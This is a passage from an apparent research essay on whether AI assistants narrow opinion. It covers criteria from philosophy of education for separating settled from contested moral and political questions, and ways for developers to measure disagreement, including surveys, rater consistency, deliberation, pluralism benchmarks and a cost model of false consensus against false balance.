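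Those who doubt that narrowed answers narrow users' thinking can argue that users don't simply accept whatever an assistant writes. Users consult it only for some purposes, give its advice less weight than their own judgement, and sometimes learn new arguments from it.

Evidence supports each part of this reply. In a survey of 2,499 people in the UK, Luettgau and colleagues found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified users' requests in political conversations and found that 89.5% of their messages involved looking up information, writing or handling documents. Much of this is practical, such as dealing with public services.

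Krügel and colleagues note in their review that research on advice generally finds people stick too closely to their first estimates. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, a surprisingly large number of responses moved against the AI, often because the person had misread which side it took. Abdulhai and colleagues offered an assistant to 55 people, and 12 of them refused to let it write any of their essay.

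Chatbots can also expose people to a wider range of arguments. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot did so even when participants knew it was an AI. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans talked with chatbots that posed as supporters of one party or the other. Hostility between the parties fell when a supposed opponent agreed with the participant or a supposed ally disagreed, although participants' positions on the issues hardly changed.

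This reply, supported by Hewitt's results, is strong against the claim that assistants have already narrowed opinion, but it is less reassuring about the future. An assistant supplies considerations when people use it to look things up or draft text, so political use isn't harmless just because it is practical. The evidence that people discount advice comes mostly from studies of numerical estimates, and Krügel and colleagues argue that moral dilemmas are different because people welcome help with a painful choice. A bot that joins a discussion is also one of several participants, while a person asking about the friend may read one reply and stop.

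### A trial over months

Experiments with deliberately persuasive or norm-violating chatbots do not show what ordinary narrowed answers do. The persuasive chatbot in Hong Kong argued against each user's first rating, and the voice in the Russian study recommended what most people reject. A narrowed assistant instead repeats one answer, usually a widely acceptable one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) assigned chatbots rhetorical strategies for changing minds on political issues. Hewitt and colleagues gave their models no such instructions and describe the changes they found as modest by comparison.

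Records of real conversations reflect ordinary use more closely. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that such records can track people over long periods but can't by themselves establish what caused a change. People who rely on an assistant for moral advice may have differed from everyone else before they started using it.

A year-long trial with three groups could settle much of this question. One group would use an ordinary assistant. A second would use the same model, with its answers altered to give different users different defensible verdicts and considerations, written equally well. A third would use web search without AI summaries. Researchers would not ask participants to discuss politics or ethics, but would record how often they did and how similar the replies were.

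Every few months during the trial, and again some months after it, participants would give their views on a fixed set of questions and list the reasons they could think of on each side. For each question, the researchers would report how far individuals moved, how far the average moved and how much the spread of views changed. They would count reasons separately, because people might keep their views but forget the arguments against those views, which is closer to what Mill feared. Since people talk to one another, it would be better to assign assistants by town or workplace than by individual.

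Such a trial would need to be large, because spread is hard to measure precisely. Researchers would need about 3,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference in standard deviation, assuming opinions are roughly bell-shaped. They would need more if they assigned whole towns instead of individuals, and fewer if they measured everyone's views beforehand. The questions should include settled ones, such as whether to humiliate a child for spilling milk, because a narrower spread of opinion on those would be an improvement.

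## Criteria for telling settled questions from contested ones

A narrower spread of opinion is an improvement only if the question is settled, so judging narrowed answers requires a way to tell settled questions from contested ones. Philosophers of education have argued about this since at least 1971, because a teacher, like an assistant, speaks to many people who tend to believe what they hear. *When to teach for belief* (Tillson, 2017) explains a distinction from the philosopher Michael Hand that underlies the debate. A teacher teaches a claim directively when she intends to persuade pupils that it is true or false, and nondirectively when she wants them to understand it but leaves the judgement to them.

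### Four criteria

The simplest criterion is the behavioural one, which Charles Bailey proposed in 1971. Under it, a question is controversial if people in fact disagree about it. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, explains that Bailey treated controversy as a social fact that can arise in any area of knowledge. Nobody has to judge anyone's reasons, so a partisan teacher can't treat a question as settled just by calling the other side irrational. But the criterion also makes some questions controversial that should be treated as settled. For a 2014 assignment, eighth graders in California had to examine whether the Holocaust happened or was propaganda for political and financial gain. Since Holocaust deniers exist, Bailey's criterion would permit the assignment. Requiring a minimum number of dissenters would rule it out, but a falsehood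 would still count as controversial if enough people believed it.

Robert Dearden proposed the epistemic criterion in 1981: a question is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. Hand defended this criterion in a 2008 article, and Tillson finds two arguments for it in Hand's work. If a teacher stays neutral on a claim that decisive evidence supports, her pupils may conclude that evidence does not determine what they should believe. If she tries to make them believe a claim that the evidence leaves open, she must rely on something other than the evidence, such as pressure, and that is indoctrination. She should therefore try to make pupils believe a claim when the evidence for it is decisive, and only then.

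The political criterion relies on the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties. David Aldridge's *Reading Task*, a guide to an earlier article by Hand, explains that a moral question is controversial on this view if those values neither commend nor condemn the conduct at issue. A democracy can't be neutral about equal citizenship, because its laws already commit it to a side, but it should not choose a citizen's religion. Matthew Clayton and David Stevens defend a related position, that all politically reasonable people must be able to accept both a school policy and its justification. Tillson (2023) disputes this position in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*.

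Hand objects to the political criterion because philosophers disagree about which values a liberal state endorses, and because the limits on what a state may force people to do don't apply to what a school may teach. For example, the state should not force anyone to eat vegetables, but schools rightly encourage eating them.

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy proposed the politically authentic criterion in *The Political Classroom*. Under this criterion, a question counts as controversial if it is live in public debate, for instance because parties are campaigning on it or courts are hearing cases about it. They argue that schools should prepare pupils for debates with real consequences, even if some of the positions are irrational. A pupil who will soon vote on a question needs to be familiar with the arguments that campaigners will use.

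### Five test questions

The criteria agree on some familiar questions and part on others:

| Question | Behavioural | Epistemic | Political | Politically authentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was slavery wrong? | Settled, unless a few dissenters are enough | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| Is human activity warming the climate? | Contested | Settled | No answer | Contested in some countries |
| Should governments tax carbon? | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested in many countries |
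| Should assisted dying be legal? | Contested | Contested | Unclear | Contested in many countries |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Contested | Contested | Contested | Settled in most countries |

The only complication in classifying slavery is how many dissenters the behavioural criterion requires before a question counts as controversial. If any disagreement is enough, the morality of slavery became controversial again in 2014, when the Islamic State group published a pamphlet defending the enslavement of Yazidi women.

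The criteria differ most clearly on whether human activity is responsible for climate change. The scientific evidence that it is responsible is overwhelming, and many people's doubts do not weaken that evidence. Xin (2026), in *Not up for debate*, describes such a question as epistemically settled but socially unsettled. The political criterion gives no answer, because basic liberties have no bearing on atmospheric physics. By the politically authentic criterion, the question is open wherever a major party disputes the science. Hess and McAvoy could avoid that result by applying their criterion only to policy, and Tillson describes it as a proposal for the political sphere.

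Assisted dying is hard to classify by the political criterion because both sides appeal to the same public values, and it is unclear which side those values support, if either. In 1997 six philosophers, including John Rawls, told the US Supreme Court that the constitution protects a dying patient's choice to end her life. The Court unanimously disagreed. Many opponents also appeal to equal citizenship because they fear that a legal option to die would put pressure on disabled people to take it.

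Eating meat is the reverse of the climate case. Hardly any large party proposes to ban it, so the question is closed by the politically authentic criterion. Yet philosophers who know the same facts about farms and animals disagree about whether it is wrong, and the lack of political campaigns on the issue doesn't weaken their arguments. The criterion leaves each person to decide whether to eat meat, but only because it treats diet as a private choice, which begs the question against anyone who thinks animals have claims of their own.

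The epistemic criterion does best on these five questions. It classes the climate question as settled, although the public still disputes it, and the meat question as open, although there is little public dispute about it. Bezalel similarly argues in *Of Conspiracy and Controversy* that the behavioural and political criteria fail for conspiracy theories, and that the epistemic one is necessary but not sufficient. The epistemic criterion's weakness is that somebody has to judge what reason allows.

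### Who counts as informed

U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The Epistemic Criterion* describes the view of the philosopher Emily Robertson, who counts a question as open when no answer yet satisfies most informed people. In her account, the fullest controversies involve real disagreement, reasonably competent people on each side, lasting emotion and a matter of public concern. Disputes between experts and much of the public lack competence on one side, while disputes only among experts, such as one over what killed the dinosaurs, lack the emotion and the public stakes.

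It is fairly easy to say who is informed about the climate, but much harder to say who is informed about assisted dying. A palliative nurse has seen how people die, a disabled patient knows how doctors talk about lives like hers, and a philosopher knows where the standard arguments fail. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Education*, Balg (2023) uses professional philosophers as a practical stand-in for moral experts, because skill in argument and knowledge of ethical theory probably help. He accepts that someone can be a moral expert without being a philosopher, or a philosopher without being a moral expert.

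Balg cites a 2020 survey in which 86% of specialists in applied ethics agreed that abortion is generally permissible, and 74% that capital punishment is not, but Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats the ethics of abortion as contested. Whether the survey undermines that judgement depends on how much dissent keeps a question open, and Balg says no general threshold is easy to find. It also depends on who becomes an applied ethicist, since a profession can attract people who already share an outlook. In any case, counting specialists' opinions can't replace the epistemic test, which is whether the other 14% are making a mistake.

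Dearden acknowledged that "serious and mature people can be in disagreement precisely over what is controversial", and wondered whether the matter then depends on who can enforce a view. Hess uses the term "tipping issues" for questions that move between open and closed, and Xin gives abortion and same-sex marriage as examples. Two people can agree that same-sex marriage is legitimate but disagree about whether the question is closed. Such a disagreement can be as bitter as one about the answer, because people who consider a question closed may see any debate on it as bigotry.

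Bertucio doubts that anyone can apply the epistemic criterion to morality at present. He draws on Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that people in modern moral debates start from premises that can't be weighed against each other. One person starts from a patient's right to control her life and another from the belief that a life is not ours to end, and neither can show the other wrong. Bertucio infers that when educators call a question closed, they are only announcing what most of them, or the loudest, prefer. Hand answers a similar worry by saying that conscientious people do reach agreement on important questions in most areas of life.

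Each seems right about different questions. People with very different starting points agree that slavery was wrong, so incompatible premises don't always prevent agreement. But Bertucio's warning applies to the questions where a criterion would be most useful. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) describes the same risk in practice, that teachers will mistake a controversial moral standard for an uncontroversial one.

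### Whether reasons can settle a moral question

If reasons never settled moral questions, as a more radical objection holds, even slavery would be contested. Against this, Hand argues in *A Theory of Moral Education* that reasonable disagreement does not extend to all of morality. Many moral standards are controversial, but he thinks some basic ones have a justification that is hard to dispute. These include prohibitions on stealing, cheating and causing harm, and requirements to keep promises and treat others fairly. He argues that human groups always risk conflict and the breakdown of cooperation, and that these standards reduce the risk.

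Balg replies that this shows the standards are useful, not that they are true. He also thinks Hand should look for consensus among experts, not in society. Hand's argument has another gap on two of the test questions, slavery and eating animals. Slave societies could cooperate well enough to last for centuries, so the need for cooperation justifies condemning slavery only if enslaved people already count as members whose cooperation must be fair. Animals don't make agreements with us, so the same argument gives little guidance about eating them.

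The case against slavery doesn't depend on Hand's foundation, though. Its defenders relied on false claims, such as that the people they enslaved were naturally inferior or better off in bondage. They also imposed on others what they would never have accepted for themselves. People can recognise these as errors without agreeing on a theory of ethics. In the survey that Balg cites, 27% of specialists in normative ethics favoured deontology, which centres on duties, 20% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 17% favoured virtue ethics. Despite their differences, these theories support the same verdict on slavery.

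In *Revisited*, Hand (2026) surveyed the objections to his 2008 article and argued that one of them, which he calls the value worry, fails. A defender of the epistemic criterion does not have to show that reasons settle every question of value. The criterion is useful if reasons settle some of these questions and leave others open.

Religious belief is a harder test for Hand's criterion. Hand applied it to whether homosexual acts are wrong. He examined three arguments that they are, found none rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable. Aldridge calls this a bold move and suggests that critics look for a better argument in the work of the philosopher John Finnis. In *The Epistemic Criterion*, Cooling (2014) objects to using the criterion as the only way to identify controversial issues, and also discusses a "diversity criterion".

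A believer could extend this argument using Hand's own premises. Hand accepts that the evidence about many religious propositions is ambiguous and that reasonable people disagree about them. If it is reasonable to believe in God and in a particular scripture, it may also be reasonable to accept a moral rule that follows from them, which would reopen the question that Hand treats as settled.

The best reply is that justifying a specific religious rule takes far more than belief in God. A believer must also hold that God issued the rule, that the text records it accurately, that she has interpreted it correctly and that it still applies. If each of these four claims is 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 24%. She may have good reason to be surer of each step, so this doesn't show that she is irrational. But because the rule depends on these further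 claims, a question can't become contested merely because someone gives a religious reason. Otherwise, a slaveholder who quoted scripture would have made slavery contested.

### How firmly to teach a settled answer

Whether a question is settled or contested doesn't determine how hard a teacher should push the answer. Warnick and Smith (2014), in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, call for flexibility and for soft-directive teaching, in which the teacher tells pupils which position seems most reasonable and why, and asks them to think about how she might be wrong. Warnick and Smith also reject Hand's claim that neutrality on a settled matter teaches pupils to disregard evidence. Pupils who get a mathematics problem without its solution conclude that the teacher wants them to work it out, not that it has no solution.

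Tillson accepts this reply and makes another, against Hand's argument about indoctrination. Evidence can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable. A Christian teacher could give honest reasons for her faith and persuade some pupils without trickery or pressure.

Tillson rejects both of Hand's arguments but still defends the epistemic criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong or uninformed is harmful. His example is that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. Suppose only doctors knew this, and a smoker with lung cancer asked why nobody had told him. It would be shameful to answer that he had never asked. On such matters a teacher should pass on what experts have established. She should not teach an answer as true when the evidence leaves room for others, since that would make pupils more confident than the evidence justifies. Tillson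 treats expert consensus as the sign that a question is settled, because teachers can seldom assess the evidence themselves.

He objects to using the soft-directive style for everything, because pupils might come away as sure that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs as they are that dinosaurs existed. The criticism is fair, but a teacher can be gentle about both claims and still tell pupils that the dinosaurs' existence is certain and the asteroid explanation is likely. Tillson's 2023 version of the criterion, that schools should promote confidence in proportion to the evidence, allows for this. Settled and contested questions then lie towards opposite ends of a scale, with many questions between them.

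*The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues* (Gregory, 2014) argues instead that teachers should guide how pupils inquire and not try to persuade them of anything. Tillson thinks this asks too much of pupils on technical subjects. If a class discussion casts doubt on special relativity, the most likely explanation is that the class has not understood it.

Pushing a settled answer too hard can also backfire. Xin argues that universities may strengthen the suspicion that politics drives the science when they refuse a platform to people who deny climate change. Levy (2026), in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, holds that most people who reject settled expert opinion are broadly rational and believe what they have most reason to believe. He recommends acknowledging this and being realistic about how people produce knowledge. Neither treats the science as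 open, but both reject the assumption that a settled question calls for a curt answer.

All of this concerns teachers, and Tillson says he is much less clear about how far the criterion should matter outside teaching.

### When equally informed people disagree

Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill evenly in their heads. One calculates $43 each and the other $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. Balg takes this case from the philosopher David Christensen. Many philosophers think each friend should now be much less sure of her answer, and the arithmetic supports this view. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, there is a 9% chance that only the first is right, a 9% chance that only the second is, and at most a 1% chance that both are wrong in different ways. Given that they disagree, the probability that the first friend is right is about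 9/19, or 47%.

The friends are epistemic peers, people who have equally good evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Conciliationism is the view that peers who discover a disagreement should both become less confident. Balg adopts it and concludes that when moral experts are widely divided, they can't pass on their own views as knowledge. Thomas Kelly and others dispute conciliationism. They might say that if one friend added correctly, her good reasoning still counts for something even though the other made a mistake.

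Peers are harder to identify in ethics. The friends can check their old bills, but nobody has a list of correct answers about assisted dying. Each side can therefore treat the other's opinion as proof of poor judgement, and anyone who always does this never has to learn from an opponent. It seems fairer to judge opponents by how well they reason about matters both sides agree on.

The number of people on each side matters too. If independent judges are each right 60% of the time, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. A majority of seven to three gives odds of 1.5 to the fourth power, or about 5 to 1. By the same rule, the survey result on abortion (about 124 of 144 specialists) would give odds of more than a billion billion to one. That figure isn't credible, because ethicists read the same papers and teach one another, so their votes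 are far from independent, and there is no proof that each of them is right more often than not.

A person can lose confidence in a view and still consider it defensible. Balg points out that two people can both be reasonable even if at most one of them is right. Someone can think assisted dying should be legal, be only 60% sure, and regard the question as contested.

Disagreement may also affect what people should do. In an example that Balg borrows, Trina's employer pays for her travel, and the airline refunds her fare because the trip was so bad. She and a friend disagree about whether she may still claim the fare from her employer. Most people would say she shouldn't, even though neither friend has convinced the other. The same caution might favour giving up meat, since eating it could be a serious wrong and abstaining probably isn't one. But caution doesn't help with assisted dying,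 because making a dying person suffer against her will may be as grave a wrong as helping someone to die who would have changed her mind.

### When the consensus was wrong

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery that asked readers whether they would want the same treatment. Their fellow Quakers passed it from meeting to meeting and took no action. Quakers in the region did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776. An observer in 1688 who relied on majority opinion, public values or live political debate would not have considered it settled that slavery was wrong, and might well have considered it settled that it was acceptable.

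The epistemic criterion can fail in the same way, depending on what "reason" means. Dearden defined it as the "body of public knowledge, criteria of truth, critical standards and verification procedures" developed by a given time. This definition explains how questions about the far side of the moon stopped being controversial. Bertucio objects that, for moral questions, the definition implies a whole age cannot reason badly. The criterion is more defensible if it concerns the quality of the reasons people could have given at the time, whether or not many accepted them. By that standard, the four settlers already had a sound argument, and few of their neighbours had a good reply.

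*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), an AI research paper, sorts issues into "consensus" and "pluralism". It counts an issue as consensus if it has a broadly established legal foundation, scientific conclusion or ethical convention, and its examples of regional consensus include local laws in force. By that rule, the legitimacy of slavery would have been a regional consensus in Mississippi in 1850. Of the three kinds of support, only scientific conclusions depend mainly on evidence.

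Agreement among many people can make a shared error look more convincing. Balg cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns independent judges who choose between two answers. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a prejudice makes each judge right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

Some of today's moral consensus is probably wrong, though history doesn't show which parts. A consensus is more suspect when the people who agree benefit from it, or when those it harms have no say. Both apply to the acceptance of eating meat, since most people enjoy meat and animals can't object in words. They apply much less to the modern rejection of slavery, which won out after long argument and as more of the people affected gained a voice. Past mistakes about slavery are a reason to re-examine comfortable beliefs, but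 they are a poor reason to reopen the question of slavery itself, because people reached the modern view by correcting those mistakes.

### Dividing mixed questions

The question of carbon taxes can count as contested under all four criteria, but parts of it are settled. Stray and colleagues seem right that the question as a whole has no single objective answer. Still, someone who classifies only the whole question may present established climate science as one side's opinion.

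One way to separate the factual part of a question from the value part is to ask whether both sides would still disagree if they agreed on every relevant fact. If they would, they differ over values too.

| Question | Settled fact | Open factual question | Contested value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should governments tax carbon? | Human activity is warming the climate | How much a given tax would cut emissions | How much to give up for people not yet born |
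| Should assisted dying be legal? | Some dying people suffer badly despite good care | How often a change in the law would lead people to feel pressure to die | How to weigh choice against protection |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Pigs and cows feel pain | How rich the experience of fish is | How much an animal's interests count against ours |
| Should you report the friend? | What the benefit rules require | Whether she would stop if you asked her | Loyalty against fairness to other claimants |

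The contested part can greatly change the answer. Economists use a discount rate, an annual percentage by which they reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At 1% a year, preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $370 today, and at 5% about $7.60. Two people who agree on all the climate science can therefore want very different taxes. The discount rate itself depends partly on a forecast of how rich future people will be and partly on a judgement about how much their welfare matters.

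Some values are also uncontested. Nobody can defend giving less weight to the harm of a flood because the victims have darker skin. After dividing a question into facts and values, one therefore still has to apply the epistemic criterion to each part separately.

The factual and value parts of a question are not always easy to separate. People who call assisted dying "killing" and people who call it "care" are both judging it as they describe it. They may also disagree about which facts are relevant, which is partly a disagreement about values. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes standards for evaluating AI answers, addresses part of this problem by sorting prompts into types, with different standards of neutrality for factual questions and "should" questions. Under its standards, an answer should also correct a loaded premise without overcorrecting. But a single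 prompt can contain questions of both types, so each standard of neutrality may apply to only part of the answer.

A question with "should" in it can also have a settled answer. Suppose a parent asks whether she should refuse the measles vaccine for her son so that he won't become autistic. Both sides want to protect the child, so they disagree about whether the vaccine causes autism. It doesn't, so her reason for refusing is mistaken.

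## Applying the criteria to a model's answers

The question about the measles vaccine is easy to classify because one well-studied fact decides it. For most value-laden questions, a developer applying the epistemic criterion needs evidence about whether people can reasonably disagree. The developer could run opinion surveys, ask experts, study disagreement among the people who rate answers, or find out what people still disagree about after learning the facts and thinking them over, but all of these methods can mislead.

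### Surveys, experts and documents

Surveys are inexpensive, and an even split is at least a reason not to give everyone the same verdict. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, 49% supported keeping privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% preferred equal treatment of all races and religions. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites this survey and notes that views differed between groups. Among Malay respondents, 73% wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. Wu and Bodhwani give an extreme example of how an overall split can hide such differences. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour an option, a model that swaps the two groups' views still matches the overall split exactly.

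Surveys also count answers from people who have no opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of research on this, starting with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same question months apart answered almost at random on several political issues. Suppose 60% of respondents have a view, 90% of those agree, and everyone else guesses. The survey will show a split of 74 to 26, which makes opinion look much more divided than it is among people who have a view.

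Agreement among experts is better evidence, but only on subjects they know about. The physicians in Chandak's study were often divided. Their training helps them predict what will happen to a patient, but it gives them less authority on how to weigh her wishes against her safety.

A developer could also count documents, which is faster than asking people. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) breaks an answer into separate claims and has a language model compare each claim with a set of retrieved documents. A claim has conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The method classified 93% of 2,293 test cases correctly. But some of those cases contain planted falsehoods, such as a passage naming Joe Biden as the author of *Dreams From My Father*, and the method is supposed to report a conflict there too. It therefore detects disputes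 among documents, but someone still has to judge which documents to believe.

In the paper's own example, someone asks whether we should all get vaccinated, and the documents that contradict a flat yes are about exceptions such as severe allergies. The answer should mention those exceptions, but it doesn't need to present a general case against vaccines.

### Real splits and careless ratings

Developers already have plenty of data on disagreement because they collect ratings for training, but a 60 to 40 split among raters can mean very different things. In one pool, 60% of raters might firmly prefer silence about the friend who kept claiming housing benefit, and 40% might firmly prefer reporting her. In another, 20% might prefer silence while the other 80% click at random, which also produces a 60 to 40 split. If the developer asks again a month later, everyone in the first pool will repeat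 their answer, but only 60% of the second pool will (the 20% with a view, plus half of the guessers).

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this kind of instability in existing data. In PRISM, people from many countries rated chatbot replies, and the same person sometimes rated nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between prompts that meant the same thing.

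The team also classified 44 cases in which someone had given inconsistent scores to the same exchange. It judged that 25 of them reflected no preference, mostly because the content gave no basis for one. Another 14 were what psychologists call constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One rater gave 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side of it each time. On contested questions, an inconsistent rater may be torn rather than careless, so a developer that discards every inconsistent rating will lose some ratings from people who see merit in both sides.

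Discarding raters also changes the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the least consistent raters in PluriHarms, the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency isn't just noise that cancels out. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, though, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent. The paper leaves open whether filtering would produce better models.

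Repeating questions can't always distinguish a prejudice from a considered view, because both can be stable. It may also fail to reveal that raters interpret a question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, yet both may answer consistently.

The format of the rating task can also hide agreement. If raters must pick one reply, one will always win, even if they would have accepted several. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians rate replies to 107 prompts. Three people judged each prompt, accepting or rejecting each of its three replies separately. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one reply. A reward that kept only the most accepted reply would have dropped the others. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

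The 79% figure is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and accepting replies at random at that rate would give about 80% of prompts more than one majority-approved reply. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for instance, some people accepted a second reply because it weighed moral principle against the risk to a career. Even so, two replies can both be acceptable without taking opposite sides, so a question isn't contested just because people accept more than one reply to it.

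A developer could learn much more from its raters by changing the task for a small sample of questions. It would ask each question twice, some weeks apart and in different words, allow "either" and "no opinion" as answers, and ask raters for their reasons. If the raters were really split, they would still disagree after the delay and the rewording, and each side's reasons would make sense to the other.

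A model could help choose which questions to sample. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which arguments people would interpret differently. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.80 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1), compared with 0.51 for random guessing. However, they counted an argument as subjective if even one annotator differed from the rest. If four annotators each make a mistake one time in ten, 34% of arguments would count as subjective even when nobody really disagrees. The annotators were also identifying the values behind an argument, not judging whether it was right. Such a model could flag questions for closer study, but it shouldn't be used to classify them.

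### What survives reflection

The evidence closest to the epistemic criterion is disagreement that remains after people have learned the relevant facts and heard the best opposing arguments. An ordinary survey can't isolate it. Opinions drew closer together in the deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used as a comparison, so information or conversation must have reduced some of the original disagreement.

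Organisers would also test whether participants can state the other side's case in terms its supporters accept. If people who pass that test still disagree and neither side can find an error in the other's position, the question is very probably contested.

This method has its own weaknesses. Whoever writes the briefings and picks the experts can bias the result, and participants may agree just to get along. A prejudice they share can easily persist through several weekends of discussion. Deliberation is also far too expensive to use for every question users ask. A sensible developer would use surveys and ratings to find doubtful cases, and save deliberation for questions that many people ask or where a bad answer would do serious harm.

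### Which views to include

Once a developer decides that a question is contested, it has to choose which views to report. Models already exclude some views. *POW* (2025) tested which political positions models would argue for, and found that most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions or for economically right-wing but socially liberal ones, though most would present fairly extreme left-liberal views. A developer might defend leaving out authoritarian positions, but it would struggle to defend leaving out free-market liberalism, which major parties in many democracies have championed.

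Under Wikipedia's due weight rule, editors give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources and usually leave out the views of tiny minorities, so the article on the Earth doesn't offer a flat Earth as an alternative. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger objects to this rule in his *Nine Theses on Wikipedia*. His 2002 draft of the neutrality policy told editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute" and never to imply that one side is correct.

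Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let people's own opinions determine the list of views. They recruited 1,208 people, chosen to resemble the US population, and used 60 questions on politics, religion, family and similar subjects. Each person took three questions. For each, they wrote down their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated how well the answers of eight models represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). The team grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. The score is

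coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found,

averaged over the questions. On gun control, for example, the team found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version counts each view by the number of people who hold it, which gives the same answer 0.66.

After adjustment for question difficulty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 highest. An answer that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, which implies about six viewpoint groups per question. A typical answer therefore satisfied a little over two of the six. On the weighted version, seven of the eight models scored lower than a hypothetical model that always satisfied only the largest group.

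If a view counts as covered whenever any of the eight models covers it, the score rises to 0.69. This is some evidence that consulting several assistants helps, although the best of eight noisy ratings will always look better than a single one.

These scores probably make the models look narrower than they are. With about 60 people per question, a group of 5% is three people, and their average rating could easily miss the cut-off by chance. Someone may also feel only partly represented by an answer that presents their view well but also presents three others. The benchmark also has no test for whether a view is defensible, so a model loses points for leaving out a group that shares a factual mistake, just as it would for leaving out any other group.

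Due weight and the weighted score both favour prominent views, but they measure prominence differently. If 30% of the public believes that a vaccine causes autism, that belief gets a weight of 0.3 in the benchmark and almost none on Wikipedia, except as a subject for correction. The view that eating meat is wrong might get more weight on Wikipedia than in the benchmark, since few people hold it but many philosophers have published arguments for it. Due weight seems better for the factual parts of a question, but for values its results depend on who gets published. An article based on the respected sources of 1688 would have left out the four settlers who protested against slavery that year.

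A combined rule might work better than either. The answer would include a view if informed people hold it and its opponents can't find an error in it. Popularity would affect only how much space the view gets. The developer should also include a popular mistake when users have probably heard it, and identify it as one.

Automating the benchmark would make it cheaper, but developers shouldn't yet use predicted ratings to choose between models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on 15 political questions, and report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. In each of those comparisons, however, they replaced only one model's ratings with predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from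 seventh place to first. The models' scores are close together, which makes any ranking unstable.

### Weighing the two errors

None of these measures gives certainty, so a developer will sometimes treat a contested question as settled (false consensus) or a settled question as contested (false balance). Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Let p be the probability that the question is settled, C1 the cost of false consensus and C2 the cost of false balance. Giving one verdict does harm if the question is contested, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Presenting several views does harm if the question is settled, so its expected cost is p × C2. One verdict is the better choice when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, or

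p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If false consensus is four times as harmful as false balance, the developer should give one verdict only when it is more than 80% sure that the question is settled. If false balance is four times as harmful as false consensus, being more than 20% sure is enough.

The assistant could also give a verdict together with the best case against it. Suppose C1 is 4, C2 is 1, and the loss from this option is 1 if the question is contested and 0.4 if it is settled. This option is then the best of the three when p is between about 0.63 and 0.88.

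These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the harms and people disagree about them for good reasons. Someone who shares Mill's fears about the loss of dissent will see great harm in false consensus, while a doctor who treats children with measles will see great harm in false balance about vaccines. The harm also depends on the question and on how many people rely on the assistant. The most serious difficulty is that estimating the harm can require an answer to the disputed question. A person who regards assisted dying as killing will think it very harmful to present it as a reasonable option, and a person who regards a ban as cruelty will think the same about presenting the ban as reasonable. The formula can't settle these disputes, but it can show when they affect the choice. If p is 0.95 or 0.05, both sets of estimates above lead to the same choice.

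### Do models give way to doubters?

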